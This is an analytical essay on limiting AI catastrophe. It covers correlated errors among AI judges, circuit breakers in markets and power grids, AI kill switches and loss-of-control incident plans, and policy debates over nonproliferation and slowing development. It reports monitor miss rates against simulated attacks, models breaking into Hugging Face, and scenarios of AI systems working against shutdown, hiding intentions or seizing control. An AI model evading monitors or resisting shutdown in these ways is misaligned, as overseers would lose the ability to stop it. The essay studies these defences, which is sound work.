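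Companies increasingly use one AI model to check another's work, often assuming that models from different developers make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) tested this assumption on the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

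Such overlap makes voting much less useful. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A standard formula converts k voters whose errors have an average correlation of φ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The measured correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Part of the overlap may reflect ambiguous items, since Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

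Voting can even reduce accuracy when some voters are better than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the vote could not identify which one was right.

How often a group of models all fail together cannot be worked out from measuring them in pairs. If three models are each wrong half the time, and their errors look independent in every pair, all three could be wrong together a quarter of the time or never. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs was 2.3%. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate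 could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

Buying the second model from another company helps less than one might expect. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

chance that both accept a false claim = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the chance that both accept a false claim from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate while leaving the correlation at 0.36 cuts that chance to 4.2%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a similar pattern when they read judgements from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation by the same amount, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they used another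 method to read the judgements, the rate rose slightly.

Redundancy helps even when the redundant programs sometimes fail together. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance. The paper traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions that all the programs had to follow. Yet a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed in the tests.

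The benefit is therefore real, but smaller than it would be if failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a larger study in which voting among five AI-written programs achieved less than half the expected gain. It warns against having similar models write software, defend it and test it, because defence in depth depends on independence. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same reasoning to making AI itself safe: several mediocre techniques can beat one very good one, but only if they rarely fail in the same situations.

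All of these experiments measured unintentional mistakes. Two models that miss the same mathematics problem need not share a secret loyalty or a wish to seize power, so the results give only limited support to Demski's worry about similar training. They are more relevant to using AI for protection. If one model screens DNA orders and another company's model checks its decisions, both might miss a cleverly disguised order. An ultraviolet lamp in a waiting room would work even if they did.

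## Automatic shut-off and recovery

A *circuit breaker*, unlike an air filter, has to detect a problem, but it tracks only one simple measurement and acts automatically when that measurement crosses a set level. This can cut R to almost nothing. If the breaker fails or nobody has installed one, people can still try to recover by absorbing the damage and rebuilding.

### Five seconds in May 2010

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 36 minutes. A computer program was selling futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to the official report quoted in *The Flash Crash*, the program sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. At 2:45:28, when buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange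 stopped trading in the contract for five seconds.

Prices then steadied and began to rise. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave buyers time to return. The company has an interest in this explanation, but the timing supports it. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery began while the original seller was still selling.

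The pause covered only the futures. SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* recounts that the trouble then spread to individual stocks, because the systems of firms that normally stood ready to trade paused when prices moved too fast. Each pause protected one firm but left the market with fewer buyers. The Dow Jones average fell about 9%, which was not enough to trigger the breaker for the whole stock market. The breaker's lowest threshold at the time was a 10% fall, according to the SEC, the American market regulator.

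Regulators lowered the thresholds in 2013 and based them on the S&P 500 instead. The SEC's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* gives the current rules.

| Level | Fall from the previous day's close | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | All trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 2 | 13% | The same |
| 3 | 20% | All trading stops for the rest of the day |

Individual stocks now have circuit breakers too. If a stock's price reaches the edge of a permitted band around its recent average and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes.

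The Level 1 halt was triggered on four days in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. On 16 March the index fell past the 7% threshold one second after the market opened. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm, though nobody can know how it would have behaved without them. The index still closed 12% down on 16 March, since a halt gives buyers time to think but does not change the bad news they are reacting to. Exchange staff halted futures trading by hand after hearing of each breach on a conference call, which took about a minute.

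### Two power grids and a reactor

Power grids have breakers that automatically cut off customers when the frequency falls too low. American grids run at 60 hertz (Hz), and the frequency drops when customers use more power than the generators supply. In Texas, relays start cutting off customers at 59.3 Hz to restore the balance.

In the early hours of 15 February 2021, extreme cold was shutting down Texan power stations faster than operators could compensate. The grid's frequency fell below 59.4 Hz at 1:51 a.m. and reached a low of 59.304 Hz. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by FERC and NERC, which oversee the American grid, explains that after nine minutes below 59.4 Hz, relays that protect the power stations' machines would have disconnected another 17,000 megawatts, perhaps blacking out the entire Texas grid. Operators brought the frequency back above 59.4 Hz after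 4 minutes and 23 seconds by ordering large cuts to customers' supply.

The operators' cuts also did unforeseen harm because some of the customers who lost power were gas producers and processors that supplied fuel to power stations. Most of these companies were not on the lists of customers to protect. At least 210 people died during the cold spell, most of them from causes connected to the power cuts.

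On 28 April 2025, automatic defences in Spain and Portugal worked as designed but could not prevent a blackout. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, puts the first major loss of generation at 12:32:57. The lines to France and Morocco disconnected 24 seconds later. Relays cut off customers, which is the right remedy for a power shortage, but this collapse began with excessive voltage, which tends to rise further when lines carry less power. Spain had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but operators had to connect it by hand, and about 42% of its capacity was still disconnected when the collapse began.

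A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown, or *SCRAM*, stops the chain reaction within seconds when a measurement such as temperature or pressure leaves its safe range. The fuel keeps producing heat after the shutdown. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then disabled their cooling and three cores melted. An automatic shut-off needs to measure the right thing and leave the system in a safe state.

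### Stopping an AI system

A large AI system has no single off switch because it runs on many computers at once. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes what companies are building instead. At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads other models' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

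OpenAI says this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight. If it is right, 30 minutes would have been quick enough in that case, but it would be far too slow for a failure like the Spanish one.

An automatic shut-off also fails if its detector misses the attack. When Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, the monitor caught 8 every time, 12 only some of the time, and 20 never. Repeating the check would help with the 12 but not with the 20.

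A shut-off can also become too dangerous to use. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that organisations should never deploy AI in a way that makes emergency shutdown unsafe, and that if they find they have, the system should stop safety-relevant work until they can shut it down safely again. A hospital that could no longer treat patients without its AI system would not meet this standard, even if the switch worked.

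### Accidents, adversaries and three classes of response

The fullest plan for such emergencies is *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), by Ross Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University. It considers cases in which people have lost control of AI systems and regaining it would be either "extremely costly" or "impossible". People need a response plan for the extremely costly cases, but no response will work in the impossible ones, so the only useful work is trying to prevent them.

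Gruetzemacher divides the extremely costly cases by cause. In an *accidental* loss of control, no system is trying to escape human authority. For example, many AI agents might compete for electricity or money so quickly that people cannot intervene. Breaking the connection between the agents ends the problem, so he recommends circuit breakers that act automatically and reset easily. If a breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

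In an *adversarial* loss of control, an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to stop it. A breaker that resets after 15 minutes would let the system resume. Gruetzemacher instead recommends escalating in steps, an idea he takes from nuclear strategy. Each harsher step requires approval from more senior officials and stays in force until the threat is confirmed to be gone.

He also sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt.

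| Class | Scale | Against an accident | Against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

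Breakers fit accidents less well than the table suggests. Gruetzemacher's accidental category also includes a gradual growth in dependence, in which people lose the skills to run things themselves. A breaker suits a runaway trading loop, but when dependence grows over years, no measurement changes suddenly enough to trip it.

He deliberately leaves out detection and verification, which he considers crucial and very hard, so his framework deals with R and leaves D to others. But his whole scheme depends on responders telling an accident from an adversary, and he acknowledges that he has not worked out how they would do it. If they mistook an adversary for an accident, they would switch it back on too soon. The opposite mistake would keep hospitals and factories offline long after the danger had passed.

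Escalation also takes time because each step requires a decision, though rehearsal may reduce the delay. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants had to work out what the attack meant and recommend a response.

### When to shut down

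Suppose an alarm has a probability p of being real. Shutting down costs C, and if the alarm is real, it averts a loss of L. Shutting down is better than doing nothing if

p > C / L

If a shutdown costs $100 billion and averts a loss of $10 trillion, it is worth ordering only when the chance that the threat is real is at least 1%. Officials who always acted at exactly 1% would, on average, order 99 needless shutdowns for every necessary one. The 100 shutdowns would cost $10 trillion, the same as the loss they averted. A single alarm from the laboratory detector described earlier has a 0.94% chance of being real, which is just too low to justify a shutdown.

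A hundred billion dollars is roughly the cost of the Texas disaster, which S&P Global (2021) estimates at $80 billion to $130 billion. Few leaders would knowingly cause a disaster of that size on a 1% chance of a real attack, even if the expected losses justified it. The 1% threshold also applies only if the shutdown works. If it would stop only half of real attacks, it would avert half as much loss on average, and the threshold would rise to 2%.

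Officials can often wait and find out more. Say the alarm has a 5% chance of being real, and an hour's investigation would settle the matter. Let h be the chance that a real attack passes the point of no return during that hour. Shutting down at once costs $100 billion. Waiting has an expected cost, in billions of dollars, of

0.05 × (10,000h + 100(1 − h))

At h = 10% this is $54.5 billion, so officials should wait even though 5% is well above the threshold. At h = 30% it is $153.5 billion, so they should shut down immediately. Waiting and shutting down are equally good when h is about 19%. A sudden attack therefore justifies acting on much weaker evidence than a slow attack that would do the same damage.

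Gruetzemacher proposes a threshold that does not use probabilities. He considers a class of measures justified once the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the measures would do. This suits an accident that grows visibly. Before a decisive event, however, the damage so far is close to zero. Officials would have to count the loss they expected, because if they waited for the damage to reach $100 billion, they would probably be too late.

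### Why the largest switch needs a person

Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuited to Class 2 measures because a false alarm would be so destructive. Cutting off power and production could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. He wants extremely strong evidence and the highest political approval before anyone uses such measures. Under the decision rule, the threshold for acting is also higher, at 10% rather than 1%, if the shutdown would do a tenth as much harm as the catastrophe it averts.

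An automatic trigger would also have many chances to go wrong. A detector that checks once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year. If each check has a one in a million chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false shutdown in a year is about 41%. Reducing that to 0.1% would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 500 million checks. Nobody could confirm such a rate by ordinary testing, because false alarms would occur only about once in a thousand years. Stock exchanges can tolerate much less reliable triggers, because a needless halt stops trading for only 15 minutes.

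Gruetzemacher allows that a breaker with an extreme threshold might be useful if the loss of control has already damaged people's ability to carry out a shutdown. He also suggests that shutdown may have to be the default if infrastructure operators cannot reach anyone with authority. That default would guard against an attacker who cut communications, but a severe solar storm could also trigger it by cutting them.

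Requiring a person to decide also has a drawback. Gruetzemacher concedes that officials may be unable to get such strong evidence quickly. If an attack takes only hours, a rule that demands near certainty may mean they never act.

### From "impossible" to "extremely costly"

Gruetzemacher's most hopeful claim is that engineers can turn some impossible cases into extremely costly ones. He builds on work by RAND researchers who look for physical and mathematical limits that apply even to a superintelligent system. If people could make such a system's success depend on something it cannot do, they would not have to outthink it.

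One of his examples is a physical shut-off, controlled by people, that could rapidly shut down every large power source and could not be overridden through a computer network. Restarting the power sources would require two people to authenticate themselves in person. He would also have robots stop working unless they regularly received a cryptographic authorisation from infrastructure under human control. The hardware would enforce this requirement, so changing the software would not bypass it.

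The robot rule is attractive because the robots stop unless people keep telling them to continue, whereas normally people have to notice a danger and send an order to stop. If each authorisation lasts 24 hours, a robot army could work for at most a day after people stopped renewing authorisations, even if they could not reach a single robot. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar operating licence for AI chips.

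These measures have to be in place in nearly every robot, chip or power station before the emergency. Gruetzemacher says his examples would need much more technical detail. He wants experts to compile an exhaustive list of the conditions that keep control recoverable, but does not know which organisation could do this. If even one condition is missing, it could be impossible to regain control.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, a forum post about the RAND work, points out that success would also protect against a state or company that used an obedient AI to seize control. But this protection depends on who controls the authorisation. If one office could stop every robot in a country, whoever captured that office could disarm the army and threaten every factory. Requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone withheld authorisation would reduce this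 danger but would slow an emergency shutdown.

### Food, power and government

Cheaper recovery also makes shutdown easier to justify. If food reserves and backup power cut the cost of the $100 billion shutdown to $20 billion, the threshold for justifying it falls from 1% to 0.2%. Gruetzemacher similarly argues, without numbers, that leaders are more likely to authorise drastic measures if they know that people will survive them.

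The Iberian blackout shows how quickly a grid can recover in good conditions. Restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation. A report from the German university FAU (2025) explains that gas and hydroelectric plants and the links to France and Morocco were crucial. Many power stations need electricity to start, so a neighbour with a working grid helps. Texas has only limited links to other grids. Community Impact's *Texas power system was less than 5 minutes from collapse* (2021) reports that, according to the head of the state's grid operator, a statewide blackout could have taken weeks or longer to fix. After a Class 2 shutdown across many countries, there might be no working neighbour.

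Food has to last until deliveries resume. If a city has enough for S days and deliveries continue at a fraction f of their normal rate, its stock lasts

S / (1 − f)

A two-week stock of food lasts four weeks if half the usual deliveries continue, and ten weeks if 80% do. Keeping some lorries and warehouses running without computer networks may therefore help more than doubling the stock would. Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He says no state has acted on their findings.

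Someone also has to decide which hospital gets fuel first, and others have to accept the decision. Governments keep continuity plans for this, but Gruetzemacher doubts that they would work at the necessary scale. He would consider a recovery inadequate, however fast, if it restored the infrastructure but left a small group with much more power than before.

### When someone can prevent recovery

All this planning assumes survivors are free to rebuild. After a blackout or an epidemic, they may lack fuel, skills or time, but nothing is deliberately undoing their work. So even a slow recovery can succeed if enough people and supplies remain.

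A seizure of control may be much harder to reverse than damage to infrastructure, even if it leaves every power station intact. The new rulers can arrest the people named in the continuity plan, take over the food reserves and keep the backup network switched off. Gruetzemacher expects outcomes in his "impossible" category to be "locked-in indefinitely", although he does not think they would all involve extinction.

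Suppose people have an independent 5% chance each year of removing a ruler. Their chance of succeeding within 20 years is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A junta that depends on soldiers who can change sides is in roughly this position. If the ruler instead tightens control so that the chance halves each year, from 5% to 2.5% to 1.25% and so on, the chance that people ever succeed is only about 10%. Most of that chance falls in the first two years.

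People can recover from a seizure of power only while the ruler still depends on someone who can refuse to cooperate, or while outsiders are strong enough to intervene. A ruler who faced neither constraint could let people restore electricity and grow food while still preventing them from regaining control.

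## What prevention must do when response cannot

If nobody can stop a decisive event midway or undo it afterwards, the only protection is to prevent it. Prevention then has to succeed every time, for as long as the danger lasts. A fire brigade, by contrast, is doing well if it saves nineteen houses out of twenty, because the town survives losing one. Prevention also places a heavier burden on people than response does, because it restricts everyone who might cause the harm, most of whom never would.

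### A small chance, repeated

If an irreversible event has the same chance h of happening each year, the chance that it happens within n years is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% each year, the total chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, over a century and about 63% over a thousand years. Keeping the total for a century to 1% would require cutting the yearly chance to about 0.01%.

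Adding actors raises the risk just as adding years does, which is a simple argument for nonproliferation. If ten groups could each cause the event, each with an independent 0.1% chance per year, the chance of at least one such event in a century would again be 63%.

The total risk is much lower if the yearly risk falls over time. If the yearly chance starts at 0.1% and halves every ten years, the total never exceeds 2%, however long people wait. Buying time therefore helps most when people use it to make the later years safer. The 0.1% is an illustration, since nobody has measured the yearly risk of a decisive event involving AI.

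### Drawing from the urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

Building an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where a piece of glass, some metal and a battery were enough. No police force there could have confiscated all the glass. A government that banned nuclear physics would have had to explain why, and the method would have leaked or scientists abroad would have discovered it.

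His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop a small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when their vital interests are at stake.
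- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Persuading would-be destroyers to change their minds would help little. Bostrom suggests that halving their number might cut the risk from easy weapons of mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a new weapon would require. If that number could lie anywhere across three to six powers of ten, halving the group covers only 0.3 of a power of ten, or 5% to 10% of the range.

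That leaves policing and global governance. To stop individuals, states would need to watch people closely enough to catch anyone who began preparing an attack. In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

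False alarms would also be a problem. If the software wrongly flagged one wearer in a thousand each day, officers would have to check eight million innocent people. Bostrom also mentions locking up anyone who seems more than 1% likely to try to destroy a city. At that threshold, police could jail 99 innocent people for every plotter. He expects the public would accept this ratio after losing a few cities, but perhaps not before.

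Domestic surveillance would not stop a country from using a weapon that rewarded whichever side struck first. Bostrom thinks preventing such a strike requires an institution that could make every state comply.

He says little about the disadvantages of these measures because he considers them well known, and he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh them. He acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Surveillance equipment that could stop a lone attacker would also help a ruler find everyone who planned to resist, so a world that built it would be more exposed to a permanent seizure of control. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way and warns against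 relying too heavily on governance.

Bostrom argues that governments may not be able to wait for a specific danger before building such a system, because they could need its protection soon after they see the danger, or even before. Action can also be slow when the danger is already known. During the Cold War, it was widely accepted that nuclear war was possible, and disarmament could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort achieved only limited cuts.

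He also proposes a milder policy, *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. For example, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. This requires no tags or world government, but if attack remains easier than defence in the long run, it only delays the danger.

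### When slower adoption pays

Economists have tried to calculate how much caution is worth. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case some sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

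When the two technologies suit a sector equally well, a planner should switch that sector to the new one if

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

N and O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, so the left side is the gain from switching now. On the right, μ is the chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket is the present value of the total loss from being stuck with the new technology. It depends on the damage δ (as a multiple of the sector's output), the growth rates g and the discount rate ρ, which measures how much less people value future output.

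In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the chance of disaster starts at 20%, a disaster would arrive after 20 years on average, and half the sectors could not switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows at 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. The table applies their rule to these numbers.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Sectors that should have switched, if the new technology grows 0.6 points faster | If it grows 1.8 points faster |
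|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. Surprisingly, a better technology should usually spread more slowly. The more capable it is, the more damage a disaster would do. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay loses relatively little of them.

Irreversibility is essential to this result. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero and the planner should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better. The damage must also be large. When it is smaller than what the new technology produces, faster growth becomes a reason to adopt sooner. The starting probability, which Acemoglu and Lensman set at 20% by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, also matters a great deal. At 2%, all sectors should switch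 within about 14 years in the slower-growth case, rather than about 43.

Acemoglu and Lensman's most questionable assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. They defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. But some of the failures of 2026 came to light only because models were acting on real websites. If people learn about the danger through use, they learn less by waiting, and Acemoglu and Lensman accept that trying the technology in a few sectors first might then be better. Their model also leaves out rival countries that gain by moving faster, and it concerns adoption, which an attacker doesn't need to wait for.

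Without regulation, companies would adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of any damage it causes. A tax could correct this if it matched the damage each sector might do to others. Where regulators cannot set taxes that precisely, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and allowing it freely elsewhere. Unlike nonproliferation, which limits who can have AI, this rule limits what people use it for.

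### The case against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation can mean requiring licences to build powerful models, limiting chip exports, or banning the release of models that anyone can download. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor urge governments to reject nonproliferation in favour of resilience.

Much of their case is that enforcement will get harder. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and training costs keep falling. A criminal can ignore a licence requirement, and inspectors can't watch every data centre once a small one is enough to train such a model. Governments would need increasingly harsh measures to get the same result.

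Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation creates a single point of failure. If a thief leaks a restricted model, or someone finds a much cheaper way to train one, the protection disappears everywhere at once, and a society that relied on it may have built few other defenses. If most products use the same few models, one flaw exposes them all, as when computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Windows. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies also means that only their own researchers have the access safety work requires.

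In a May 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, restricts people other than those who would do the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

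Nearly every measure that could prevent a decisive event is extraordinary by this test, because it has to be taken before any harm occurs. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes warranted. They call chip export controls a modest measure and object mainly to steps such as licensing each new release. They ask supporters of stronger action to say where they would stop, because otherwise demands for more power will grow with each new model.

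They offer two American precedents. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

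These are good examples of governments overestimating a danger, but society could have survived underestimating either one. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that nuclear nonproliferation has been somewhat enforceable, at enormous cost, because a bomb requires enriched uranium. They see no such physical bottleneck for AI. Advanced chips come closest, but controlling them does more to limit who can train a leading model than who can run one that is already public. Because open models are only months behind the leading ones, Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend on defences.

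They acknowledge that the main weakness of their alternative, resilience, is that it requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and power companies to act together, which the American government is bad at organising. A president acting alone can restrict a company, which makes restriction tempting even where it works less well. A decisive event could happen before that cooperation improves.

### Speculative risks

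Narayanan and Kapoor also object to using estimates of the chance of catastrophe to justify restrictions. AI catastrophe has no *reference class* of similar past events, like the millions of car accidents insurers use to set prices, and no precise model, like the rules that let a poker player calculate the odds. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

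Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk *speculative* if the true risk might be zero and further research could settle the question. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and more measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes mostly from how events will unfold. They class a catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong goals as speculative, and want governments to fund research that would reduce the uncertainty.

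In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project rejects this distinction. Forecasts of nuclear war also vary widely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI will erode social trust, although nobody has a precise model of that either.

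The AI Futures Project's other argument comes from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In early March 2020, some people extrapolated the growth in cases and expected a disaster. Others thought this relied on too many unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread outside China as it had in Wuhan. The AI Futures Project warns against treating great uncertainty about a danger as certainty of safety. COVID-19 is a favourable example for this argument because the disaster happened, and the reply also mentions the comet scare of 1910, which came to nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly told governments to ignore speculative risks, so the reply reads more into that category than they wrote.

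It was reasonable to wait for better evidence about the asteroid YR4 because astronomers could measure its path years before the possible impact in 2032, and observing it did no harm. With an AI system that might be hiding its intentions, the first decisive evidence could be its attempt to take control.

Wide disagreement about probabilities also matters less for cheap measures than for expensive ones. Suppose a measure would reliably prevent a loss of $10 trillion, and estimates of the risk range from 0.1% to 10%. Everyone should accept the measure if it costs less than $10 billion and reject it if it costs more than $1 trillion. Between those figures, the decision depends on which estimate one believes.

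### Common ground and real conflicts

The two camps agree on many of the less demanding measures. Both want AI developers to be more open about their systems and report incidents, and both support legal protection for whistleblowers and more international cooperation. The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps 75% allies. Yet in May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan could point to no concrete federal action even on proposals both camps support. Most of these measures help people notice danger sooner. A whistleblower might reveal a secret loyalty during the preparation phase, but somebody would still need the power to act on the report.

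Other measures reduce one danger by increasing another.

| Measure | Danger it reduces | Danger it increases |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing powerful models for anyone to download | A few companies or officials controlling AI | Attackers obtaining it, or a dangerous system that nobody can recall |
| Limiting powerful AI to a few developers | Misuse by small groups | A coup by those developers, or one flaw affecting everyone |
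| Having several competing regulators | One captured or mistaken regulator | Failure to impose a rule everywhere in time |
| Monitoring everyone continuously | An attack by a few people | A ruler whom nobody can remove |

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this conflict and think compromise is unlikely to resolve it. For now they would cautiously promote competition and open models, while preparing to change course if AI does not develop as they expect. This approach is sensible for a regulation that a legislature can repeal, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and a group that has used exclusive access to take power may be just as hard to dislodge. The logic of Acemoglu and Lensman's model favours delaying whichever step would be hardest to reverse.

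The AI Futures Project considers part of the conflict exaggerated. It expects large companies to reach dangerous capabilities before open models do, so it does not want to ban open models while leaving those companies alone. Rules for the companies, or treaties between countries, could reduce both the concentration of power and the danger from misaligned AI. The project also questions whether wider access would make a crisis easier to manage. By analogy, a government trying to cut off a terrorist group's money would find a few large banks easier to deal with than thousands of cryptocurrencies.

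In July 2026 the group proposed a plan to pursue both aims. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, make AI companies more transparent, and spread power among more companies and countries. Spreading power makes a coup harder, but it also increases the number of developers that must comply with the slowdown.

### A six-week delay

Some AI developers have begun to favour slowing down as well. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that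 safety work could keep up.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says the company wanted time to protect the model's files from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to projects such as alignment.

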